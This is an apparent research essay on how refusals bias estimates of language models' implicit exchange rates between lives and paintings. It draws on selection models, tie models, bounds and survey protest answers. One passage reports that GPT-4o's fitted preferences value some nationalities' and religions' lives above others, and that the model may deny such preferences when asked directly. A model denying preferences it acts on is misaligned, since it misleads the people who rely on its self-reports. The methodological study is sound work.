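In a Tobit model, whether the researcher sees the threshold depends only on its value. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977; published in *Econometrica* in 1979) treats this as a special case of a selection model, where a second variable, possibly correlated with the first, determines what the researcher sees. One of its examples is women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who work. Among these women, the random part of the wage may no longer average zero. Its average is proportional to both its correlation with the random part of the decision to work and the inverse Mills ratio φ(v)/Φ(v), where v measures how likely a woman is to work, and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution.

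Leaving this term out of a wage regression can bias the estimates, just as leaving out any other relevant variable can. For example, having children may appear to lower a woman's wages even if it only affects whether she works. In the paintings experiment, a word such as "die" might appear to change the model's threshold even if it only makes the model refuse more often.

Because the choice here has two values instead of a continuous range, the analyst uses two linked probit equations. Let u = b(x − t) be the average advantage of the paintings and v = a + cx + dz the average willingness to answer, where z is some other feature of the prompt. Each has normal noise with variance 1, and the two noise terms have correlation ρ. The model picks the paintings if u plus its noise is positive, and answers if v plus its noise is positive. Then

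P(refusal) = 1 − Φ(v)

P(paintings) = Φ₂(u, v; ρ)

P(life) = Φ(v) − Φ₂(u, v; ρ)

where Φ₂(u, v; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below u and v. The log-likelihood adds the log of the matching probability for every reply, and the threshold is still the t at which u = 0. If ρ is zero, the likelihood splits into one part for refusing and one for choosing, and dropping the refusals does no harm. A negative ρ means that the model tends to refuse when it leans toward the paintings.

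Data from a single N can't determine the correlation ρ. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 times at N = 1,000, and it chooses the paintings 263 times, chooses the life 437 times and refuses 300 times. These counts fit exactly if ρ is −0.6 and the forced-choice share of the paintings is 50%, but also if ρ is 0 and the share is 38%, or if ρ is 0.6 and the share is 28%.

With several values of N, the normal shape of the noise and the straight lines for u and v determine ρ in principle. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, rely mainly on assumptions of this kind. But the inverse Mills ratio is almost a straight line over much of its range, so its effect is hard to separate from that of N. Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026), in *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, describe a ridge in the likelihood,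 along which very different parameter values fit about equally well, and use informative priors to limit the problem. Strazzera and Calia (1999), in *A Sample Selection Model for Protest Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses*, still prefer a selection model to dropping protest answers when the likelihood is flat, because its wide intervals at least show the uncertainty. They compute these intervals from the likelihood profile by fixing ρ at a series of values and refitting the model at each one. A threshold study could likewise publish its threshold at each value of ρ.

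A better remedy is a variable z that changes how often the model refuses without changing what it prefers, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Suppose a second wording reduces refusals in the example from 30% to 5%. If ρ is −0.6, the model then chooses the paintings about 453 times and the life about 497 times, so the paintings' share of the choices rises from 38% to 48%. If ρ is zero, the share stays at 38%. Comparing the two wordings therefore shows whether refusals depend on the choice, but only if the second wording doesn't affect preferences. If it made the paintings more attractive, the analyst would mistake the change in preference for selection.

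Good candidates for z are hard to find. Option order may affect refusals, but it also changes choices, as in the constant "A" answers that Mazeika and colleagues report. An instruction such as "you may decline" will probably change how often a model declines, but it may also change which option the model picks. In the study by Cedro and colleagues, changing from third to first person more than halved GPT-4o's price for waiting. A provider's output filter with adjustable strictness would be a much better candidate, because it acts after the model has written its reply. However, it would correct only for replies the filter blocks, not for questions the model itself declines to answer.

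Lafférs and colleagues instead grade reluctance among people who did respond, using their ratings of the interview, and treat nonresponse as the most reluctant category on that scale. A threshold study could grade replies as plain choices, choices with a disclaimer, and refusals. If the paintings made up 30% of plain choices and 60% of choices with a disclaimer at the same N, the fitted model would give them an even higher share of the choices hidden by refusals. That seems reasonable for a language model that becomes gradually more reluctant, but not for a filter that blocks certain words.

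A selection model with a single ρ suits one-sided refusals, like those in case A, better than refusals on close calls. In case B, the refusals at N = 10,000 remove a larger share of the would-be life answers than of the would-be paintings answers, which calls for a positive ρ. At N = 100, they remove a larger share of the would-be paintings answers, which calls for a negative ρ.

### Refusal as a third outcome

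A three-outcome model estimates the probabilities that a language model will choose the life, choose the paintings or refuse, without assuming that every refusal hides a choice. It can describe what the language model does when free to refuse, even if no forced-choice threshold exists. To estimate that threshold, the analyst still has to assume something about what the language model would choose if it couldn't refuse.

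An ordered logit places the three outcomes on one scale, with refusal in the middle. It has two cut points, c₁ and c₂, and a common slope:

P(life) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(x − c₁)))

P(paintings) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − c₂)))

Refusals account for the rest. In case B, the fit recovers the slope of 2 exactly and puts the cut points at 316 and 3,160 paintings, the same thresholds that the two codings gave. Their midpoint on a log scale is the true threshold of 1,000 only because the refusal band is centred on indifference.

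The data don't show that it is. The model also fits perfectly with the lopsided band, but the midpoint is then 3,160. An ordered logit therefore estimates the band's width and location, but where indifference falls within the band is an assumption.

A multinomial logit drops the idea of a middle category. It gives each outcome a weight and divides by the total:

- life: 1
- paintings: exp(b(x − t))
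- refusal: exp(a + cx)

The odds of choosing the paintings over the life are exp(b(x − t)), whatever the weight of the refusal. Removing the refusal option doesn't change those odds, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The two choices are equally likely at x = t, as they are after dropping the refusals from the data. An analyst who uses a multinomial logit to estimate t assumes that a language model forced to choose would split its refusals in the same proportion as its choices at that N.

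A multinomial logit can fit the data exactly and still miss the forced-choice threshold. In Case A, the language model refuses 60% of would-be paintings answers, so there are always three refusals for every two choices of the paintings, and the refusal weight is a constant multiple of the paintings weight. The logit therefore fits every share at every N, but it gives a threshold of 2,870 when the forced-choice threshold is 1,000. A nested logit can relax the independence assumption by treating refusals as a close substitute for one option, but the analyst then has to decide which option.

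Plotting the share of refusals against N can help choose between the two statistical models. In an ordered logit, refusals peak between the cut points and become rare at both ends, whereas in case A they keep rising toward 60%. The plot can rule out a statistical model that describes refusals badly, but it can't show what the language model would have chosen instead of refusing.

### Models built for ties

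Statisticians worked on a similar problem in sports and taste tests, where some comparisons end in a tie. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) shows how their models relate to the two logits above.

Rao and Kupper's model is an ordered logit with cut points equally far from indifference, so it is the same model as in case B. Davidson's model is a multinomial logit in which the weight of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' weights. If u = b(x − t) is the advantage of the paintings, the weights are exp(u/2) for the paintings, exp(−u/2) for the life and a constant ν for the tie.

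The two models can be compared at t = 3 and b = 2, with tie parameters chosen so that both predict 46% refusals at N = 1,000. At N = 10,000, refusals fall to 22% in Rao and Kupper's model but only to 36% in Davidson's. Excluding refusals, the paintings' share of the choices at N = 10,000 is 94% in Rao and Kupper's model and 88% in Davidson's, which matches the forced-choice share. Davidson started from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options depend only on their own merits. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Rao and Kupper's model violates this axiom. The violation is why dropping refusals made the curve in case B too steep.

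The two models give different slopes but locate the threshold in the same way. Both treat the options symmetrically, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen when u is zero. If the data follow either model, the threshold is the N at which the life and the paintings are chosen equally often, which is also the threshold found by dropping or splitting the refusals. The extra parameter improves the description of refusals but does not correct for any reluctance to choose one option in particular.

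Davidson's model doesn't always fit better than simpler methods, either. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), it fit clearly worse on two measures than counting ties as wins for both sides, counting them as half-wins or leaving them out. The paper calls this unexpected, since the other methods are ad hoc.

A tie can mean different things. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024), it means that judges could not tell which of two districts had more honour-based abuse, so it is natural to read it as near-equality. Arnaudo and colleagues asked language models to name the features on which two texts differ, and treated an unmentioned feature as the third outcome. They point out that this outcome was the most common and reflected a lack of salience as much as similarity, so they estimate separately whether the model mentions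 a feature and which text ranks higher on it. Similarly, a model that refuses to weigh a life against paintings may be objecting to the question, and an analyst who counts the refusal as a tie rules out that possibility.

The indecision model of García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana uses data from both presentation orders, so it can locate the point of equality even when the refusal band isn't centered on it. Suppose the language model refuses when u is between 0 and 2 if the paintings come first, which puts the middle of the band at 3,160 paintings. If the life comes first, it refuses when u is between −2 and 0, and the middle is at 316. This bias depends on position, so averaging the two midpoints on the log scale cancels it and gives 1,000. A bias from reluctance to sacrifice a person doesn't cancel, because it is the same in both orders.

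Allowing a third answer can also make estimates more precise. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 observers, with 40 trials at each of 11 stimulus levels in each order. Data with an "undecided" answer gave more accurate estimates than the same number of forced choices, which recovered the two boundaries very poorly. The simulated observers were designed to follow the indecision model, and their underlying judgements did not depend on which answers the experiment allowed. A language model may not behave this way, so allowing a third answer might not bring the same gain in precision.

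### Indifference or incomparability

A threshold of 1,000 is a sensible summary if a model refuses because it rates the life and 1,000 paintings as equally good, but less so if it doesn't rank them at all. Philosophers separate the two cases with the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers are apparently not equally good either.

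In the paintings experiment, three questions can test whether a model that declines to choose is exactly indifferent. The researcher first finds a number of paintings, say 1,000, at which the model declines to choose between them and the life. The researcher then asks it to choose between the life and 1,010 paintings, and between 1,010 paintings and 1,000. If it reliably prefers 1,010 paintings to 1,000 but still won't choose between 1,010 and the life, it is not exactly indifferent between the life and 1,000 paintings.

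Random variation makes this test difficult. With a slope of 2, moving from 1,000 to 1,010 paintings raises the forced-choice probability of choosing the paintings from 50% to only 50.2%. The researcher would have to ask each version more than 400,000 times to make the difference twice its standard error. Larger improvements are easier to detect, but they test something weaker. In case B, doubling the number of paintings to 2,000 lowers refusals only from 46% to 43%, even though that model ranks every pair. Its choices shift more, from equal shares to 40% for the paintings and 17% for the life. Persistent refusals could therefore mean only that the model refuses when the two options are close in value.

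The researcher should also ask about a single painting. A model that refuses even this question may be avoiding all questions about deaths, and its refusals would pass the small-improvement test but would not show how it values paintings. Refusals that appear only over a middle range of N are better evidence that the model has difficulty with the comparison itself.

Letting models answer "can't decide" may not reveal which options they find incomparable. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models received lists of an agent's preferences and almost never answered "can't decide" when the lists left a pair unranked. The models were reasoning about someone else's preferences, so the result applies only indirectly to their own, but it suggests that choosing an option is weak evidence of a ranking.

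A successful test leaves several explanations open. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness, where one option may be better but the word "better" has no sharp boundary. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal. Others hold that one option is better but we don't know which. These disputes matter less for estimating a threshold than they do in philosophy, because vagueness, parity and incomparability all suggest reporting both ends of the range of N over which the model declines, instead of a single number in the middle.

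### Bounds

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate bounds, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. At each N, let g be the share of all replies that choose the paintings and r the share that are refusals. If the model could not refuse, the share choosing the paintings would have to lie between g, if every refusal became a choice of the life, and g + r, if every refusal became a choice of the paintings. If g and g + r both rise with N, the lowest possible threshold is where g + r reaches one half, which is the result of coding every refusal as a choice of the paintings. The highest is where g reaches one half, which is the result of coding every refusal as a choice of the life.

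| Refusal pattern (true threshold 1,000) | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, 20% of would-be paintings answers refused | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Case A, 60% refused | 1,000 | no limit |
| Case B | 316 | 3,160 |
| Lopsided band | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Server loses 20% of replies at random | 560 | 1,800 |

The true threshold always lies within the bounds, but its position between them varies and can't be determined from the replies. Repeating the questions makes the estimate of each bound more precise but doesn't bring the two closer together.

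For the data in the second row, two mechanisms with thresholds of 1,000 and 2,870 predict the same counts at every N, as noted earlier. A third mechanism, under which there is no threshold at all, predicts them too. At N = 1,000, where 100 askings give 50 choices of the life, 20 of the paintings and 30 refusals, the three compare as follows:

| What the refusals hide | Forced-choice share of paintings at N = 1,000 | Threshold |
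|---|---|---|
| Only choices of the paintings | 50% | 1,000 |
| Both, in proportion to the choices at each N | 29% | 2,870 |
| Only choices of the life | 20% | none |

Under the last mechanism, the model would have to refuse 7.5% of its would-be life answers at N = 100, 37.5% at N = 1,000 and 82% at N = 10,000. This seems an odd pattern for a model that training has made reluctant to endorse a death. An analyst who finds it implausible can assume that the model refuses at least as large a share of its would-be painting answers as of its would-be life answers. This only has to hold at the N where the two choices are equally common among the answers given. If forced to choose at that N, the model would pick the paintings at least half the time, so the threshold can't be higher than the one found by dropping refusals. The range for this data set narrows from "1,000 or more" to 1,000–2,870, and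 the range in case B narrows to 316–1,000.

Another way to narrow the bounds is to assume a limit on the correlation between answering and the hidden choice, then apply the error formula of Bradley and colleagues. The limit needs its own evidence. At N = 2,870 in the same data set, the model refuses 43% of the time. If the correlation is between −0.1 and 0.1, the forced-choice share there differs from 50% by at most about 4 percentage points, so the threshold is between roughly 2,350 and 3,500. But under the mechanism that hides only choices of the paintings, the correlation is about −0.55, and this range excludes the true threshold.

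Outside information can help estimate the missing answers. Akande and Reiter (2020), in *Multiple Imputation for Nonignorable Item Nonresponse in Complex Surveys Using Auxiliary Margins*, give the example of a survey in which 70% of the people who state their sex are women, though the population is half women. The people who left the question blank are probably mostly men. If a separate forced-choice run gave the paintings 50% at N = 1,000, the same reasoning would imply that all 30 refusals in the example would have been choices of the paintings. This works only if the forced answer matches the choice the model would have made anyway.

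## Evidence from surveys in which people refuse to trade

Economists dealt with refusals long before language models existed, because they ask people to price things that nobody sells. In a contingent valuation survey, the researcher describes a public good, such as a cleaner river, and asks how much respondents would pay for it or whether they would pay a stated sum. In the second format, each person usually sees one sum, which varies from person to person. A curve fitted to the answers gives the median willingness to pay, the survey's counterpart to the threshold. Economists first used the method in the 1960s, and health researchers later used it to value medical services and reductions in the risk of death.

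Some respondents answer "no" or "zero" when asked whether or how much they would pay for a good they value. They may think the polluter should pay, distrust the government, or find it wrong to put a price on wildlife. Economists call these protest answers and usually identify them by asking people who bid zero why they did so. Without that follow-up question, a protest looks like an ordinary answer, so it is harder to notice than a language model's refusal.

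Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 such surveys and cited estimates that protests make up 50–73% of zeros. They found no agreed rule for telling a protest from a true zero. Most studies count "I can't afford it" as a true zero, but one counted it as a protest. One study recorded true zeros when people struggled to put a price on pain or their child's safety, but others have treated that kind of difficulty as a protest. The protest rate therefore depends partly on which reasons the analyst counts as protests.

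### What protesters would have paid

Halstead and colleagues' survey about wildlife in New England shows why the direction of the bias is hard to predict. In 1989 they wrote to 1,500 households about bald eagles, coyotes and wild turkeys, and 37.5% replied. Anyone who turned down the stated sum could choose a reason from a list, and the researchers counted two of the reasons as protests. One was that the money should come from taxes and licence fees instead of donations. The other was that the animal mattered but the respondent refused to put a dollar value on it. Of 305 people, 207 bid zero, and 98 of those protested. About 63% of the protests were about the method of payment and 37% were ethical.

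Dropping the protests raised the average bid from $9.80 to $14.46. This is the same as assigning every protester the average bid of everyone else, which is too high if protesters care less about wildlife than other people and too low if they care more. People may refuse to name a price because they don't care about the survey or because they care deeply about eagles. Halstead and colleagues looked for evidence in what the respondents had actually given.

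| | Other respondents | Payment protesters | Ethical protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to wildlife management last year | 38% | 18% | 36% |
| Average donation | $34.00 | $5.23 | $27.58 |
| Would give from a $1,000 gift | $76 | $43 | $24 |

Protesters as a group gave less than the others but more than nothing, so in this survey dropping them probably overstates the average value and counting them as zeros understates it. It is less clear how to count the ethical protesters, because their real donations were close to those of people who did not protest, but they offered the least from the imaginary gift, and there were only about 36 of them.

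The researchers also tried to identify protesters from 17 other characteristics, including age, income and hunting, but their statistical classifier recognised only 27 of the 98. Filling in a protester's bid from similar people would therefore give almost the same estimate as dropping the protester. Halstead and colleagues suggest reporting a range, with protests counted as zero at the bottom and as the sample average at the top. The true value could still be above this range, because protesters might value the eagles more than the average respondent does.

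In *Protest Adjustments in the Valuation of Watershed Restoration Using Payment Card Data*, Collins and Rosenberger (2007) tried to estimate the missing values with a selection model. They asked households near the Cheat River in West Virginia to pledge a one-time donation for cleaning up the river, which is polluted with acid from old mines. Only 14.8% returned the survey. Of the 296 people who responded, 170 agreed to donate and 44 protested, mostly because they thought someone else should pay.

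The donors' estimated mean willingness to pay was $97.61 in a model fitted only to them. In a model that linked the size of the donation to the decision to protest, the estimates were $24.39 for the donors and $10.09 for the protesters. The paper's main result, that protest selection caused a 300% overestimate of mean willingness to pay, comes from comparing the two estimates for donors.

Leaving out protesters probably doesn't explain that whole gap. About two-thirds of the donors had pledged $50 or more, so $24.39 is far below what most of them said. A selection correction should lower the estimate for people whose answers are missing, and so for the population, but not the average among people who did answer. Collins and Rosenberger attribute the gap to people exaggerating when they pledge hypothetical money, which may be right but is a different problem from protest. If their corrected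 values are accepted, the treatment of protesters matters much less. The average for the whole sample is then about 14% too high if protesters are assigned the sample average and 10% too low if they are counted as zero.

In *Does “No” mean “No”?*, Dziegielewska and Mendelsohn (2007) also report a very large effect. Adjusting for protesters more than tripled the estimated willingness to pay in their Polish survey about air pollution. They asked about several kinds of damage, using both yes-or-no and open-ended questions, and asked the whole sample about protest beliefs. They counted people as protesters only if they rejected every stated sum, answered zero to every open-ended question and held protest beliefs. This rule is stricter than a single follow-up question, but it still classified 27% of the sample as protesters.

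Removing 27% of a sample, all of whom bid zero, raises a simple average by only 37%, because 1/0.73 is 1.37. The rest of the increase presumably comes from the statistical model, because a large group that says "no" at every price distorts a fitted logistic curve. Coding refusals as choices of the life caused the same kind of distortion in case A.

Other selection models also suggest that dropping protests makes estimates too high. Strazzera, Genius and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay*, found an upward bias in data on forest recreation. In their best-fitting specification, a full likelihood that estimates both equations together did better than Heckman's two-step method, which had trouble separating the correction term from the other variables. However, with the flat likelihoods that Strazzera and Calia describe, the interval for the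 correlation sometimes could not show whether there was any selection bias.

The choice of selection model also changes the result. Cho, Yen and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Willingness to Pay for Land Conservation Easements*, surveyed homeowners in Macon County, North Carolina, about a fund that would pay landowners not to develop their land. Of 321 usable answers, 182 were positive bids, 41 were true zeros and 98 were protests. An ordered probit with selection, which placed protests between true zeros and positive bids, gave an average willingness to pay of $18.56 per household per year. A Tobit with selection, which treated protesting as a separate decision, gave $13.31.

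A statistical test favoured the ordered model over the Tobit (p = 0.044), but that does not make the ordered model's $18.56 a better estimate of what protesters would pay. Both models' averages multiply the expected positive bid by the probability of making one, which in effect counts protesters as paying nothing. Most of the difference between the averages comes from the people who did bid. The ordered model put their average bid at $32.66 and the Tobit put it at $25.22, while the actual average was $24.76. The estimates are for a household with average characteristics, so they need not match the actual average exactly, but the Tobit's is closer.

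Cho and colleagues also tried changing where protests ranked in the order. When they put protests below the true zeros, the signs and significance of the coefficients stayed the same, though the log-likelihood was about nine units worse. When they treated protests as positive bids, the estimation failed, and they concluded that the protesters were probably not hidden positive bidders. The failed estimation is weak evidence for this conclusion, and the donations in New England suggest the opposite.

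### "Don't know" and "would not vote"

Unlike protesters, who give an answer, some respondents say they don't know or would not vote. Economists have tested directly what these people would have said if the survey had not offered such an option.

The first test arose from the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had asked a panel of social scientists, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to assess damage to nature. The panel recommended asking people how they would vote on a programme with a stated cost, and offering "I would not vote" as a third answer. In *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) tested the third answer in face-to-face interviews about a plan for ships to escort oil tankers through Prince William Sound in Alaska.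 They randomly assigned 300 people to the standard question and 322 to the version with the third answer. The cost was a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120.

*Using contingent valuation to value a noxious weeds control program* (Champ, Alberini and Correas, 2005) describes a similar experiment, run by mail in Colorado with participants recruited through newspaper advertisements. It included an "unsure" option and used one-time taxes from $5 to $75. The next table gives the rounded share of each answer in both experiments, combining all tax amounts.

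| Version of the question | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers, standard | 53% | 41% | 7% |
| Oil tankers, "would not vote" offered | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Weeds, two options | 76% | 24% | none |
| Weeds, "unsure" offered | 62% | 13% | 25% |

In the oil survey, the extra non-answers seem to have come almost entirely from people who would otherwise have voted against the plan. Counting them as votes against it therefore left the median willingness to pay nearly unchanged, at $45.54 with the option and $46.03 without it. Dropping them would have raised support from 56% to 63% of the remaining votes. This matches case A, in which refusals replace only one kind of answer. But the samples are fairly small, and the 95% interval for the difference in support between the two versions is about plus or minus eight percentage points, so some of the extra non-answers could have come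 from supporters.

In the weeds survey, by contrast, the "unsure" option drew people from both sides, lowering support by 14 percentage points and opposition by 11. Dropping the unsure answers gives 83% support and coding them as "against" gives 62%, and both differ significantly from the 76% in the two-option version. To reproduce 76%, an analyst would have to count about 56% of the unsure answers as votes in favour. That percentage varies across the tax amounts, but with about 70 people per version at each amount, most of the variation could be chance.

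Several differences between the surveys might explain this. A person who would not vote is abstaining, while someone who is unsure may be close to indifferent. The working paper *What do We Know about Don’t Know Responses* lists abstention, ambivalence and deception as possible explanations. An interview might also encourage deception, because a respondent may not want to reject a plan for protecting nature in front of the interviewer. Balcombe and Fraser (2007) propose a model that handles undecided and false answers together in *Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation with ‘Dont Know’ Responses and Misreporting*.

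How a study treats "don't know" can greatly change its final estimate. Champ and colleagues describe two earlier studies that each tried three treatments. In the first, Wang (1997) assumed that a person has a range of values instead of a single one and says "don't know" when the price is close to the middle of that range. Case B rests on the same assumption, and Wang fitted an ordered logit to match it. In the second, Haener and Adamowicz (1998) asked people about preserving old forests in Alberta, then asked what their household would give up each year, and used the second answer to turn each "don't know" into a "yes" or a "no".

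| Study | "Don't know" | Coded as "no" | Dropped | Using the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 30% | $2.65 | $10.23 | $11.86 |
| Haener and Adamowicz | 18% | $69 | $121 | $89 |

Wang's ordered model gives an estimate close to the one from dropping undecided respondents, as expected in case B when the band of indecision is roughly centred on indifference. Its standard error is slightly smaller, at 1.53 against 1.70. The agreement doesn't show that the band is centred, because the model assumes that it is. Haener and Adamowicz have better evidence because they asked each undecided person a second question. Their estimate lies between those from the two simple treatments, but people who could not answer the first question may have guessed at the second.

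Researchers have also used real votes to check how survey analysts should count "don't know" answers. In a telephone survey before a California vote on bonds for sewage treatment, 24.6% of people said they didn't know. According to Champ and colleagues, the survey predicted the result well if the analyst counted 50–70% of these answers as "no". In Fort Collins, Colorado, counting all uncertain answers as "no" worked well. For votes in Corvallis, Oregon, one study supported counting every undecided answer as "no", while researchers in another recommended counting only about 55% that way.

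In these comparisons, undecided people lean toward "no", but by varying amounts. The comparisons test only the overall result, so they can't show how each undecided person voted. Some probably didn't vote, and a referendum leaves them out of the count, just as dropping undecided responses leaves them out of a survey estimate.

Groothuis and Whitehead (2002), in *Does don't know mean no?*, found that "don't know" resembled "no" when a survey asked people to pay for a good, but resembled a middle response when it asked them to accept money in exchange for something. For the second case, Groothuis and Whitehead suggest calculating "ambivalence bounds" instead of a single value. A choice between a person and a collection of paintings is neither a purchase nor a sale, so the rule that "don't know" means "no" has no obvious equivalent there.

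### Refusing to trade lives

Few of these surveys involve human lives, but the Polish one does. Respondents read that about 15,000 of the 375,000 deaths in Poland each year are due to poor air quality, and that cutting pollution by a quarter would reduce this number to 11,000. They then say whether they would pay a stated sum as a one-time tax increase. Someone who says "no" may find the tax too high or object to paying for a reduction in deaths at all.

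The 27% protest rate does not measure that objection, because the survey also asked about other damage from pollution and counted only people who turned down every request as protesters. Someone who refused to put a price on deaths but agreed to pay for cleaner monuments would not count, so the survey may have recorded some moral refusals as low valuations of life.

Health researchers also use a method called the person trade-off, which asks people to weigh one group of patients against another. For example, a researcher might ask how many people would have to be cured of deafness for that to be as good as saving one life. The format is close to that of the paintings experiment because neither involves money, but a refusal can have two opposite meanings. One person may refuse because they believe no number of cures could match a life, and another because they believe it is wrong to rank patients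 and that all patients should count equally.

Suppose ten people answer this question. Seven of them give the numbers 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000, and three refuse.

| How the analyst interprets the three refusals | Median |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 20 |
| "No number of cures is enough" | between 50 and 100 |
| "Every patient counts equally", recorded as 1 | between 5 and 10 |

Coding all refusals as a strong preference for saving lives would therefore move the median in the wrong direction if respondents refused because they think patients count equally.

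Psychologists call a value "protected" if people say they would not trade it for any amount of something else. Taken literally, this refusal expresses a lexical preference. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, who described protected values in 1997, proposed that one property of these values is insensitivity to quantity, so that a person thinks destroying one species is as bad as destroying many.

People who refuse to put a price on something may still limit what they would give up for it. The ethical protesters in New England refused to put a dollar value on the animals, but offered an average of only $24 out of a $1,000 gift for wildlife management. The gift question concerned wildlife in general and asked them to consider their other financial obligations, so their answers don't directly contradict their refusal. But they do suggest that many of the protesters objected to naming a price and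 would not have given up everything else for an eagle. An analyst therefore needs more evidence than a refusal to name a price before concluding that there is no threshold.

### What carries over to language models

Of the methods used in these surveys, the experimental design applies best to language models. A researcher can randomly offer or withhold a third answer, as Carson and Champ and their colleagues did, and see which of the other two answers becomes less common when the third is offered. With 70 people in each version, the difference between versions has a standard error of about eight percentage points. With 10,000 model responses in each version, it falls to about 0.7. The researcher can also ask the same model about every amount in every wording, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, whereas a person would remember the earlier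 questions.

Asking for a reason works less well with language models than with people. Even with people, Halstead and colleagues warn that some respondents may have picked whichever reason on the list seemed most palatable. A language model will usually give a reason too, but the reason is also generated text and may not describe what caused the refusal. If a separate filter blocked the reply, the model may have had no reason of its own. Researchers can probably get better evidence by changing one feature of the question and counting refusals again. If the stated reason is that someone would die, they can replace the death with a minor injury and see whether the refusals stop.

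The finding that protesters tend to value the good less than others do should not be applied to language models, because most of the protests behind it were about payment. On the Cheat River, 81% of protesters thought that someone else should pay, and the protesters in Macon County objected to the tax or doubted that the scheme would work. A language model asked about lives and paintings is not asked to pay anything. Its refusals are more like those of the ethical protesters in New England, whose real donations were nearly as large as other people's. But that group is too small to show what a model's refusals hide, or even whether they would raise or lower the threshold.

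The usual argument for coding non-answers as "no" doesn't apply to the paintings experiment either. Carson and colleagues explain that Howard Schuman, a member of the NOAA panel, recommended this coding for "would not vote" answers as a conservative choice, because it makes an estimate of environmental damage less likely to be too high. In the paintings experiment, coding refusals as choices of the life raises the threshold and makes the model look more protective of people. This is the less cautious choice for someone who worries that the model might sacrifice a person to save works of art.

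## Published estimates for language models and their treatment of non-answers

Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a language model treats as equal to one life in another. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, asked models whether to save one person or as many as 100 animals. Cedro and colleagues estimated the prices models put on discomfort, and Didenko and colleagues compared cultural values. Neither study involved deaths, but both had to deal with missing answers.

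| Study | Answers the prompt allows | What happens to other replies | What happens if there is no usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | "A" or "B" | Not stated | They remove goods whose curve fits poorly |
| Jotautaitė and colleagues | Save one boat, save the other, or "can't decide" | They ask again until the reply is valid | The model gets the maximum score |
| Cedro and colleagues | "Yes" or "No" | Not stated | They list the price as below €0.10 or above €1,000 |
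| Didenko and colleagues | One of two actions | They drop them, and fill some in as a check | They estimate no thresholds |

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Cedro and colleagues report how many replies broke the instruction to give only the permitted answers, so readers can't check the number. It is probably small, since only about 2% of replies were unusable when Didenko and colleagues used a similar format.

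### From choices between lives to an exchange rate

The prompt in Mazeika and colleagues describes two states of the world and asks which one the model prefers. They usually ask each prompt ten times. They then fit a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The probabilities of choosing x and of choosing y always add up to one, so this model assigns no probability to a refusal.

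Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They add that asking the model directly about such preferences may produce a denial.

These rates come from comparing two fitted curves of the form a ln(N) + c, one for each good. If the curves for American and Japanese lives have the same slope a, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is exp((c_J − c_U)/a), where c_J and c_U are the constants for Japan and the United States. Utilities in the paper run from about −3 to 3, so a gap of 0.23 between the constants is small, but it gives an exchange rate of 10 if a is 0.1 and 1.6 if a is 0.5. A rate of ten to one could therefore mean that GPT-4o strongly favours Japanese lives, or that it favours them slightly and hardly responds to the number of lives.

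Mazeika and colleagues remove a good if the mean squared error of its curve is above 0.05, so a good can be kept with a typical error of 0.22 in its utilities. This corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in the number of lives if a is 0.5, but about 9 if a is 0.1. The rule doesn't remove goods whose utility barely changes with N, because a nearly flat line fits them very well, and these goods have the least reliable exchange rates. It is more likely to remove a good whose utilities jump or level off, as they might if the model had a lexical preference or gave many neutral answers over part of the range.

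Non-answers seem unlikely to have produced the rate of ten to one. If GPT-4o valued both countries' lives equally but sometimes refused when it would otherwise have picked the American lives, and the researchers dropped those refusals, the estimated rate would rise above 1. Under the formula for dropping, with a slope of 2 per tenfold increase in N, the model would have to refuse 86% of its would-be choices of the American lives to raise the rate from 1 to 10. With equal numbers on both sides, about 43% of all replies would then be refusals, and GPT-4o probably did not refuse that often when told to reply with one letter. Refusals could produce smaller rates much more easily, since refusing 30% of those choices would raise the rate from 1 to 1.5.

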